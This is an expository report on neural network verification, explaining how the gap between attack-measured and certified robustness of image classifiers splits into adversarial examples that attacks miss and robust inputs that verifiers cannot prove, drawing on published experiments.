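# The gap between attack-measured and certified robustness as a measure of progress in neural network verification

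## What attack accuracy and certified accuracy measure

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about what a trained neural network can output. Most of their work concerns robustness, the property that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs often fail on adversarial examples, which are images that differ from a correctly classified one by changes too slight for a person to notice. An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples, and a verifier is one that tries to prove that none exist.

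Papers on verification often report both attack accuracy and certified accuracy for the same network. Attack accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind one of the most successful verifiers, reports both for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On 200 test images, attack accuracy was 50.0% and certified accuracy was 44.0%, a gap of 6 percentage points. Readers commonly take this gap as a measure of how much verifiers can still improve. Whether they are right depends on what the two accuracies measure, and both depend on a single quantity for each image.

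### The smallest margin

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive exactly when the network is right. To ask about robustness one also has to fix a perturbation radius, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to each input value. A radius of 2/255 lets every pixel value move by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The allowed images then form a box around the original, and what matters is the smallest margin anywhere in the box:

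m* = min [ score of correct class(x′) − highest other score(x′) ], over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

If m* is positive, the network is robust on that image, and if m* is negative, the network misclassifies some image in the box. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness in much the same way. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to express many other properties in this form, by appending a few layers to the network so that the property holds exactly when a single output stays positive.

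Computing m* exactly takes a great deal of computation in the worst case, so in practice programs bound it from above and below. Attacks provide the upper bound. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the box, computes the gradient of the network's loss, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. Every image along the way is a real input in the box, so the lowest margin PGD finds cannot be below m*. If that margin is negative, the image is broken. If it is positive, the image may still be broken. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search is local and can stop far from the true minimum, so attacks miss some adversarial examples.

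A verifier computes a provable lower bound on m*. If the bound is positive, the input is proved robust, but a negative bound leaves the question open. An input is unresolved if the attack has not broken it and the verifier has not proved it robust.

The accuracies depend only on the signs of the two bounds. An image whose bounds are 0.1 and 5 counts as proved even though its margin is known only roughly, while an image whose bounds are −0.01 and 0.01 is unresolved. To prove an image, the verifier must also succeed against every wrong class separately. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For an image of an 8, a fast but loose verifier ruled out eight of the nine other digits but put the lower bound on the margin against the digit 2 at −0.0355. For the same network and image, a tighter but slower verifier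 raised that bound to 0.1793 and proved the image.

### From margins to accuracies

The two accuracies bracket a third number, true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly for every perturbation within the radius. It is usually unknown. The derivation takes two steps. An image that the verifier has proved really is robust, provided that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a non-robust input robust. And an image that is robust survives every attack, because there is nothing for the attack to find. The proved images are thus a subset of the robust ones, which are a subset of the survivors. Dividing each count by the number of test images gives

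certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

The right-hand inequality is easy to guarantee, since anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it. The left-hand one depends entirely on the verifier being sound. In Maleki and Adibi's testing terms, a verifier with a valid bound produces false negatives (robust images that it fails to prove robust) but no false positives. Programming errors and rounding can break that guarantee, and a table of results may not show it. For example, Wang and colleagues ran their verifier only on images that PGD had failed to break. This saves a good deal of time, but certified accuracy then cannot exceed attack accuracy in the table, even if the verifier is faulty.

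Putting the unknown number in the middle splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (attack accuracy − true robust accuracy) + (true robust accuracy − certified accuracy)

The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy has two parts: images with adversarial examples that the attack missed, and robust images that the verifier could not verify. Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 images, 600 survive the attack, and the verifier proves 450 robust. The gap is 15 percentage points, or 150 unresolved images. An exhaustive search then finds adversarial examples for 30 of those images and proves the other 120 robust, so true robust accuracy is 57%. The attack accounts for 3 points of the gap and the verifier for 12.

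If the search had broken 120 and proved 30, the gap would have been the same 15 points, but most of it would have come from the attack missing adversarial examples. The two published accuracies don't distinguish these cases, so before the search, the verifier's share could be anything from 0 to 15 points. This is the basic weakness in using the gap to measure how far verifiers fall short. The gap is an upper bound on how much more a perfect verifier could prove, and the actual amount may be smaller.

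### How a verifier proves a bound

Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Everything else in these networks is linear, so the ReLUs make verification difficult. Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two ReLUs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, the hidden units are a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y always exceeds −5. This is easy to prove by hand, because y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which never goes below −4.

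The crudest verifier computes the range of values in each layer from the ranges in the layer before. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and y is at least −8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a lower bound of −5, because the calculation allows a and b to both equal 4 when one of them is always zero.

Both units in this example are unstable, which means that within the allowed inputs each can be either on or off. A unit whose input stays positive throughout the box simply copies it, and a unit whose input stays negative outputs zero, so stable units cost the verifier nothing. For an unstable unit whose input z ranges from l to u, verifiers commonly use the triangle relaxation. It replaces the bent line of the ReLU by the triangle that just encloses it:

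output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

A relaxation of this kind includes every combination that the real network produces, along with some that it never produces, such as an input of 0 with an output of 2 here. The minimum over this larger set cannot be higher than the true minimum, so the bound is sound. In the two-unit network, the third inequality gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so y is at least −4, which proves the property.

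The triangle relaxation is often too loose to certify a robust input. For example, a hypothetical network could have one input x between −1 and 1, two units h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(x − 0.5, 0), and a margin of 0.2 + h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ is never smaller than h₂, the true minimum margin is 0.2 and the input is robust. But the triangle's upper bound on h₂ is (x + 1)/4, so at x = 0 the relaxation allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.25, which gives a margin of −0.05. The verifier cannot certify the input and no attack can succeed, so the input stays unresolved solely because the relaxation is too loose.

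Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0.5, both units are on, h₁ − h₂ equals 0.5, and the margin is 0.7. If x is at most 0.5, h₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so one split is enough to prove the input robust. The general procedure described by Bunel and colleagues keeps a list of open cases. It discards a case once the lower bound on the margin is positive, stops if it finds a counterexample with a negative margin, and otherwise splits the case again, either on an unstable ReLU or on the range of an input. Published verifiers differ mainly in which case they choose next, where they split it and how they compute the bound.

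With k unstable units, there may be as many as 2ᵏ cases. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) counted an average of 546 unstable units per image in one small MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. Enumerating 2⁵⁴⁶ cases is impossible, so verification works only because good bounds rule out most of them without checking each one.

Speed therefore matters as much as tightness. Solving an exact linear program for every case is slow. The verifier CROWN avoids this by replacing the two lower edges of the triangle with a single line, αz, where α is between 0 and 1. The whole network then has a lower bound that is linear in its input, and a short formula gives the minimum of a linear function over a box. In the one-input network above, the bound is −0.05 − |α − 0.25|, which is −0.80 when α is 1 and matches the full triangle's −0.05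 when α is 0.25. Every permitted α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve α by gradient steps on a graphics processor and stop at any point with a sound result.

CROWN cannot use the condition that comes with a split. In the first network, the case in which a and b are both on requires x₁ + x₂ to be exactly 0, so it contains almost no inputs, and y is 0 for those it does contain. A method that carries ranges forward and ignores the conditions still returns −8 for that case, and no units are left to split. Wang and colleagues added a multiplier β for each split, which brings the condition into the linear bound as a penalty term. As with α, any non-negative β is valid. The multipliers let branch and bound recognise empty cases and finish.

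A complete verifier would settle every input if given unlimited time. An incomplete verifier, such as a single pass with a relaxation, leaves some robust inputs unproved however much time is allowed. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit (theirs was 1,200 seconds per image) resolves only a fraction of its queries and so behaves like an incomplete one, though a longer limit lets it resolve more. Wang and colleagues use early stopping to their advantage, since branch and bound still returns a sound lower bound, the lowest among the cases still open. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit, and the gap depends on these as well as the network, the radius and the attack.

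### How precisely the gap is known

Verification is slow enough that many papers use only 100 or 200 test images, and the gap on such a sample is an estimate of the gap on all images of that kind. Its precision is easy to work out. With a sound verifier every proved image is also a survivor of the attack, so the gap is simply the share of images that are unresolved, and each image either is or is not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written for tests of language models, gives the usual formula for the standard error of such a share. For a gap g on n images it reads

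standard error = √( g(1 − g)/n )

A gap of 10 points on 200 images has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14 points. On 1,000 images, the standard error falls to just under 1 point. Combining the standard errors of the two accuracies as if they were independent is wrong because both are measured on the same images. For the invented network with 600 survivors and 450 proofs, that method gives a standard error of 2.2 points, about double the correct 1.1.

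The same reasoning helps when two verifiers run on the same images. On the CIFAR-10 network mentioned at the start, Wang and colleagues also ran PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes several ReLUs jointly. It proved 41.5% of the 200 images, against 44.0% for their own verifier. The attack accuracy is the same for both, so the gaps also differ by 2.5 points, or five images. Because both verifiers faced the same easy and hard images, Miller recommends taking the difference image by image, so that the results on which they agree cancel out. If Wang and colleagues' verifier proved every image that PRIMA proved and five more, the standard error of the difference is only 1.1 points. Treating the two figures as independent samples would give 4.9 points, too large to distinguish the lead from noise. The paired error is larger than 1.1 points if each verifier proved many images that the other missed, which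 is a reason to publish results for each image and not only the totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice and notes that the error can shrink to zero when two sets of results are perfectly correlated. The lead of five images has no sampling error if the claim is only about those 200 images.

The formula above describes one trained network, so it does not cover variation between networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. They verified each on the same 100 images, so the choice of images cannot explain differences in the results. Ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The experiment is limited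 to ten seeds of one small architecture, and certified accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether the seeds changed the networks' robustness or only how easy it was to prove. Still, a claim that a training method yields a smaller gap should be based on several training runs, and Le and Cao found no confidence intervals in any of the 11 papers on certified robustness that they surveyed.

### Another "gap", and papers that report error

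Some authors also use "gap" for a comparison between different networks. Adversarial training fits a network to examples produced by an attack, and the resulting network usually holds up well under attack but is hard to verify. Certified training also tightens the verifier's bounds, which yields networks that are easy to verify but less accurate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes an "ever-present gap between certified and empirical adversarial robustness", meaning how far networks from certified training lag behind those from adversarial training.

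Suppose the best adversarially trained network has an attack accuracy of 60% and a certified accuracy of 10%, while the best certified network has 46% and 45%. The gap, as this report uses the term, is the difference between a single network's attack accuracy and its certified accuracy, so it is 50 points for the first network and 1 point for the second. The 15-point difference between the best results of the two approaches, 60% and 45%, compares two different networks and is not the gap for either. A perfect verifier could raise the second network's certified accuracy by at most 1 point, so any further improvement toward 60% would have to come from training.

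Older tables are also easy to misread. Tjeng and colleagues and Salman and colleagues report error, the share of images that the network misclassifies either initially or under attack, while later papers mostly report accuracy. Subtracting error from 100% gives accuracy and swaps the bounds, so an attack's lower bound on error becomes an upper bound on accuracy, and a verifier's upper bound on error becomes a lower bound on accuracy. The figures from Tjeng and colleagues for an adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.1 convert as follows, with a gap of 3.11 points in both error and accuracy.

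| Method | Reported error | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 4.10% (lower bound) | 95.90% (upper bound) |
| Verifier | 7.21% (upper bound) | 92.79% (lower bound) |

Papers also use different names for these measures. Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" to mean true robust accuracy, whereas Maleki and Adibi shorten "certified accuracy" to "robust accuracy". In a table of accuracies, a column headed "upper bound" normally holds the result of an attack.

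## How many adversarial examples attacks miss

Counting the adversarial examples that an attack misses requires determining whether each image the attack failed to break is robust. Tjeng and colleagues were the first to do this for an MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.1. Their verifier showed that a small convolutional network misclassifies 4.38% of the test images, either unchanged or after some change within the radius, and proved the other 95.62% robust. PGD had found errors on only 4.11%, so it missed 0.27% of the test set, or 27 of 10,000 images.

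### An exact search

The verifier treats the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Each unstable ReLU, with input z between l and u and output h, gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, these force h to equal z, and if a is 0, they force h to be 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns them back into the triangle relaxation. A commercial solver then searches the box for an image on which the correct class does not have the highest score. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists shows that the image is robust. On the network above, this took an average of 3.52 seconds per image and about ten hours for the whole test set on eight processors. The solver did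 not have to split any cases for more than 95% of the images.

Tjeng and colleagues ran the same search on eleven pairs of network and radius. The table gives the percentage of test images on which their solver found an adversarial example but PGD did not, and the percentage still unresolved after the 1,200-second time limit.

| Data and network | Training | Radius | Missed by PGD | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
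| MNIST, small convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | certified | 0.2 | 1.14 | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | certified | 0.3 | 3.09 | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | certified | 0.4 | 9.76 | 0 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 0.3 | 4.42 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 | adversarial | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0 |
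| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 500 | certified | 0.1 | 2.85 | 16.45 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | certified | 2/255 | 1.61 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | certified | 8/255 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

On the five networks with no unresolved images, the whole gap between the two accuracies comes from adversarial examples that PGD missed. The worst case is the network trained for a radius of 0.4, where PGD missed 43% of the correctly classified images that have an adversarial example. On the network trained for a radius of 0.1, it missed 11%.

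The exact results for these five networks also show how much the attack and the verifier each contributed to the gaps seen before the exact search existed. At a radius of 0.4, PGD's error was 39.22%, and the best earlier verifier proved that the error was at most 62.49%. The exact value was 48.98%, so the attack accounted for 9.76 points of the 23.27-point gap, or 42%, and the verifier for the other 13.51. For the other four networks, the attack's share was between 11% and 25%. Weak verifiers accounted for most of the gap, but attributing all of it to them substantially overstates their share.

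Where the solver ran out of time, it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the attack and how much to the verifier. For the adversarially trained convolutional network, the attack's part could be anything from 0.11 to 3.11 points. The network with one hidden layer of 500 units has the largest gap in the table, 19.30 points. An older verifier, designed for the way this network was trained, proves 372 of the images on which the solver timed out, which attributes 3.72 points of the gap to the verifier and leaves 12.73 points undetermined. An experiment with a pruned copy suggests that most of the images on which the solver timed out are robust, although the copy is a different network. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, 80% of them in the first layer and 25% in the second. Ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the solver narrowed the range for error under attack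 to between 15.03% and 18.26%, compared with 14.36% to 30.81% for the original network.

An exact method finds more errors than PGD only if it has enough time to search. When GLPK, a free solver, replaced the commercial one, the search on the first network in the table found errors on 3.50% of images, fewer than PGD's 4.11%, and timed out on almost 4%.

### Repairing PGD

PGD misses some adversarial examples for mundane reasons. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three and proposes a fix for each.

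PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. If the margin is large enough, the loss and its gradient round to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Lee and Chandrakasan found a loss below 10⁻⁸ on many of the images that an attack had failed to break. They fix this by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again.

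Gradients can also point an attack in the wrong direction, because they are computed for the current pattern of ReLUs on and off, and a step changes that pattern. In one CIFAR-10 network, a single step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs and 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values. The fix is to compute the gradient through smooth substitutes for both kinds of unit and then test the resulting image on the real network.

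Some networks take more steps to break. A large CIFAR-10 network trained with an excessive penalty on its weights had an attack accuracy of 7.11% against five steps of PGD, while the same architecture without the penalty had 0.12%. After 100 steps the penalised network was also below 0.1%, so its advantage had come entirely from the short attack. Choosing the attack's starting point from an estimate of the loss's curvature lowered the penalised network's attack accuracy from 7.11% to 3.60% with the same amount of computation.

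The effect of the repairs depends on the network. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, repairing the gradient problems lowered accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 6.26% to 0.07%. For an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%. The repairs can also change comparisons between networks. Under one PGD attack, the widest of a family of networks appeared 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest, but the repaired attack reduced the difference to 0.41 points.

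Lee and Chandrakasan then asked whether their repairs explain the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy. They attacked four networks that had undergone certified training and for which the mixed-integer method had produced tight bounds. Attack accuracy fell by between 0.58 and 1.61 points, and in the best case, a CIFAR-10 residual network, it came within 0.46 points of the proved bound. One MNIST network had a known true robust accuracy of exactly 52.40%. Standard PGD gave 54.96% and repaired PGD 54.09%, so the repairs recovered about a third of the missed adversarial examples. They conclude that other causes of failure probably remain.

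Attacks may also miss adversarial examples because of faulty code. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares gradient attacks under equal limits on the number of queries, identified implementation problems that keep many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

### Searching over on/off patterns

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which searches over patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, whereas PGD searches over images. Once a pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds the exact lowest margin for that pattern. There are far too many patterns to try them all, so BaB-Attack has to find promising ones quickly.

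The attack searches for adversarial examples both top-down and bottom-up. The top-down search fixes a few ReLUs at a time and uses a verifier to compute a lower bound on the margin for each partial pattern. Among the patterns that this bound does not rule out, it prioritises those with the most negative bounds, fixes more of their ReLUs, and passes the best candidates to a mixed-integer solver, which then has far fewer units left to decide. This search goes deep into the tree quickly, whereas a verifier trying to prove robustness would spread its effort widely over the open cases. The bottom-up search starts from images that PGD brought close to misclassification. It keeps the ReLU states these images share, frees the rest, and solves the small problem that results.

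Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that very strong attacks and a verifier had left unresolved. Starting with all 10,000 test images for each network, they removed those that the network misclassified and those that any of three attacks could break: two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks by Croce and Hein that needs no tuning. They then removed the images that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that optimises both the α and the β multipliers described earlier, could prove robust. They ran BaB-Attack for up to an hour on each remaining image.

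| Network | Radius | Unresolved images | Broken by BaB-Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 42.6% |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 32 | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 6 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 26 | 2.2% |

Network F had ordinary training. The others had adversarial training, which one of them combined with certified training. A plain mixed-integer search with the same time limit did equally well on networks A, C and D but found fewer adversarial examples on B, E and F. On B, it took 2,210 seconds per success, compared with 167. Most of the successes on B depended on the near misses. The top-down search alone found adversarial examples for 6 images, and adding the bottom-up search raised that to 31.

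AutoAttack scores zero because the set includes only images it failed to break, so the table cannot show which attack is stronger in general. BaB-Attack may well fail on other images that AutoAttack breaks in seconds. A rate of 0.4% also doesn't mean that BaB-Attack is weak, since the set contains an unknown number of robust images that no attack could break.

Because the verifier is sound, every adversarial example that the earlier attacks missed must be in the unresolved set. Dividing the successes by the full 10,000 images therefore still gives a minimum for the part of the gap due to missed adversarial examples. This minimum is 0.32 percentage points on network B, 0.20 on A, 0.26 on F, and less than 0.1 on the other three. On B the earlier attacks had broken 2,271 images, so they missed at least 1.4% of the images they could have broken.

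### Why a failed attack is not a proof

These experiments found misses by doing a harder search, and an even harder one might find more. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a short argument for why no amount of unsuccessful searching settles the matter. Suppose the adversarial examples fill a fraction μ of the box, and an attack tests N points chosen independently and uniformly. The probability that it misses all of them is

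(1 − μ)ᴺ

If adversarial examples fill a fraction μ of the box of allowed perturbations, an attack that tests N independent, uniformly random points in the box misses them all with probability (1 − μ)^N. When μ is one in a million and N is 100,000, the attack misses about nine times in ten. Reducing the miss rate to one in twenty takes about three million samples. For any N, a small enough μ makes a miss almost certain. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that inferring robustness from a failed attack requires an extra assumption, either that the adversarial region has some minimum size or that the search covers the whole box.

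An adversarial region can easily be tiny in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If an image is adversarial only when each of 20 particular pixels lies in a specific half of its allowed range, the adversarial region fills (1/2)²⁰ of the box, or just under one millionth. With 40 such pixels, it fills about one trillionth.

Gradient attacks do far better than random sampling because they don't have to land in the region by chance. In the 20-pixel example, PGD can move all 20 pixels the right way at once. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds when it starts in an adversarial example's basin of attraction, the set of points from which following the gradient leads to that example. The basin can be much larger than the region itself. If it fills 1% of the box, the probability that 500 random restarts all fail is only 0.7%. If it fills one part in 10,000, that probability is 95%, and there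 may be no basin at all where the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way. Nobody knows the size of the basin for an image that has survived an attack, so surviving any number of restarts doesn't guarantee that the image is robust.

To see when PGD fails in practice, Tjeng and colleagues grouped vulnerable MNIST images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example and attacked each image from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the perturbation radius. They note that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the radius, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

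A pool of different attacks tends to miss fewer adversarial examples than a single attack. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the nearest adversarial example found by any of seven attacks with the exact nearest one, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On average, the pool overestimated the distance by between 2.04% and 4.65%. If the overestimate were 3% for every image, then at a radius of 0.1 the pool would miss only images whose nearest adversarial example is between about 0.097 and 0.1 away. That range is narrow, but the number of images in it varies by network, and the average doesn't show how large the overestimate is for the worst image.

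Marro and Lombardi also prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time attack can find an adversarial example whenever one exists. Their proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas, so it does not show how often attacks miss adversarial examples in trained networks.

Some evaluations still infer robustness from a failed search for counterexamples. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), which builds test problems with known answers, the annual competition for verifiers treats a problem as robust if no entrant finds a counterexample, even when entrants time out.

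### Tighter upper bounds from verifiers

Recent verifiers increasingly do their own searching for adversarial examples. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes one that uses the links it has computed between inputs and outputs to generate candidate counterexamples whenever a proof fails. E-Globe, the 2026 verifier by Li and colleagues, goes further and computes a new upper bound on the smallest margin m*. It writes the input of each unstable ReLU as p − q and the output as p, with three conditions:

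p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0

Since one of the two must be zero, this describes the ReLU exactly, as the mixed-integer version does, but without integer variables. A standard solver for smooth problems can then search for a low margin. Like PGD, it may stop at a local minimum, but its bound is still valid.

On the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, PGD's upper bounds averaged 0.17 above the reference minimum at a radius of 0.01 and 0.204 above it at 0.03. E-Globe's averaged 0.0005 and 0.003 above it. But E-Globe was slower, taking up to 30 seconds on problems with fewer than about 180 unstable units, while PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image.

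These figures can't be converted into percentage points of attack accuracy, because attack accuracy depends only on the sign of each bound. Li and colleagues do not report how many images E-Globe broke that PGD had not, and they tested only small, fully connected networks with ordinary training. It is not known whether E-Globe would break many of the unresolved images on adversarially trained convolutional networks.

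Researchers have been slow to include stronger attacks in their results tables. The attack column for seven widely used benchmark networks stayed the same from 2020 to 2025. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel, still uses PGD results for its "Upper Bound" column.

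### How large the attack's part has been

Researchers later attacked three of the networks from the mixed-integer experiments again, while verifiers bounded the networks' true robust accuracy to within 0.1 points. The results show how a fixed network's accuracy under attack falls as the attack improves.

| Attack | MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 |
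|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | 80.30% | 51.77% | 23.48% |
| PGD, Lee and Chandrakasan | 78.96% | 51.76% | 23.49% |
| Repaired PGD | 77.35% | 51.18% | 22.86% |
| PGD with 500 restarts and AutoAttack | – | 50.15% | 22.44% |
| True robust accuracy | 75.81–75.88% | 50.15% | 22.43–22.44% |

On the small CIFAR-10 network, standard PGD overestimated robustness by 1.6 points, while long PGD runs and AutoAttack together found every adversarial example. On the residual network, the same combination left one image unresolved. For these two networks, the attack's part of the gap came from using an attack with too little compute. On the MNIST network, standard PGD overestimated robustness by 3 to 4.5 points, depending on who ran it, and even the repaired version overestimated it by about 1.5 points.

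All three networks come from certified training because measuring how many adversarial examples an attack misses requires a verifier that can settle nearly every image, and certified training produces networks on which verifiers can do that. At a radius of 0.1, the small MNIST network from certified training had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image, compared with the 546 mentioned earlier for the same architecture with adversarial training.

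There is much less evidence on adversarially trained networks. The exact search completely settled only one, a fully connected MNIST network, on which plain PGD missed 0.71 points. On MNIST network A, the strong combination of attacks missed between 0.20 and 0.47 points. For larger adversarially trained networks, and for those with ordinary training, the range is too wide to be very useful, at 0.32 to 6.16 points on network B and 0.26 to 12.07 on network F. Zhang and colleagues say that they did not design BaB-Attack for large vision models, which current verifiers cannot handle, so neither the attacks' part of the gap nor the verifier's has been measured for those models. Even on CIFAR-10 network E, which has only two convolutional layers, an hour of searching per image found adversarial examples for 6 of the 914 unresolved images, and the verifier's part of the gap could still be anything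 from 0 to 9.08 points.

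## The 2019 study that used the gap to find a limit of convex relaxation

The gap consists of images whose adversarial examples the attack missed and robust images that the verifier can't prove robust. By 2019 researchers had built several fast verifiers based on convex relaxation, but on networks without certified training, these certified far fewer images than PGD failed to attack. Salman and colleagues asked whether a better verifier of the same kind could close this gap. They proved that there is a limit to how tight a bound these methods can give, used more than 22 CPU-years to compute that optimal bound for small networks, and concluded that it "does not significantly improve upon the gap".

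### One best bound for many verifiers

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Minimising a linear function over a convex set is usually easy. The values that a ReLU network can produce do not form a convex set, because the graph of a ReLU has a bend. A layer-wise convex relaxation deals with this one layer at a time. If z is the input to a ReLU and h its output, it replaces the equation h = max(z, 0) with

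lower(z) ≤ h ≤ upper(z)

where the lower function is convex, the upper one is concave, and the two enclose the ReLU for every z between known bounds l and u. The weighted sums between the ReLUs stay exact. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest such pair gives the triangle relaxation described earlier. With l = −1 and u = 1, its upper line is (z + 1)/2, so at z = 0 the triangle allows any output up to 0.5, although the real output is 0. If a cruder calculation had put the bounds at −2 and 2, the triangle would allow values up to 1 at the same point. The bounds for each layer come from the relaxed layers before it, so slack in an early layer widens the triangles in every later one.

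Salman and colleagues showed that CROWN and many similar verifiers, which different groups had derived in different ways, quickly compute approximate solutions to the same relaxed problem. CROWN and another verifier, DeepPoly, even give identical bounds.

Other verifiers solve a dual problem. They replace the constraints that describe the network with penalty terms, each of which multiplies the mismatch between the two sides of an equation by a number called a multiplier. They then minimise the margin plus the sum of these terms. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and the best choice gives the tightest one. This approach seemed able to give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, because a verifier can apply multipliers to the original equation h = max(z, 0) without relaxing it first.

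Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common units, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the tightest layer-wise relaxation. For example, if a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1 and its output is h, the tightest relaxation is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Once the dual variables are fixed, each ReLU contributes a linear function of z and h to be minimised. A linear function on a triangle reaches its minimum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so minimising over the ReLU gives the same number as minimising over the triangle.

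This shared bound is the convex relaxation barrier. It is the best bound only for methods that relax each nonlinear layer separately, using a range for each unit. A convex relaxation of several layers at once can be tighter.

### Computing the bound

Finding the best bound requires two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for each end of its range, and then one for every wrong class. Salman and colleagues estimate that verifying ten test images on a network with 10,000 units requires roughly 100,000 programs, or about 11 days of computation at ten seconds each. They spread around 100 million jobs over a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran a greedy verifier that sets the dual variables with a quick formula.

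The study used small fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some were trained normally, some adversarially with PGD, and some with a certified training method based on the same kind of relaxation.

For ten images from each dataset, one experiment measured the largest radius that each verifier could prove robust and the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the best proved radius. The ratio was less than 1.5 on MNIST networks with certified training and roughly 1.5 to 2 on the CIFAR-10 networks.

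For a small, adversarially trained convolutional network on MNIST, for example, the average proved radius rose from 0.073 with the greedy verifier to 0.086 with the best relaxation, while the average distance at which PGD found an adversarial example was 0.155. An image with a proved radius of 0.086 and a PGD distance of 0.155 would be proved robust at a radius of 0.08, unresolved at 0.1 and successfully attacked at 0.16. The gap at a given radius is the share of images for which that radius falls between the proved radius and the PGD distance.

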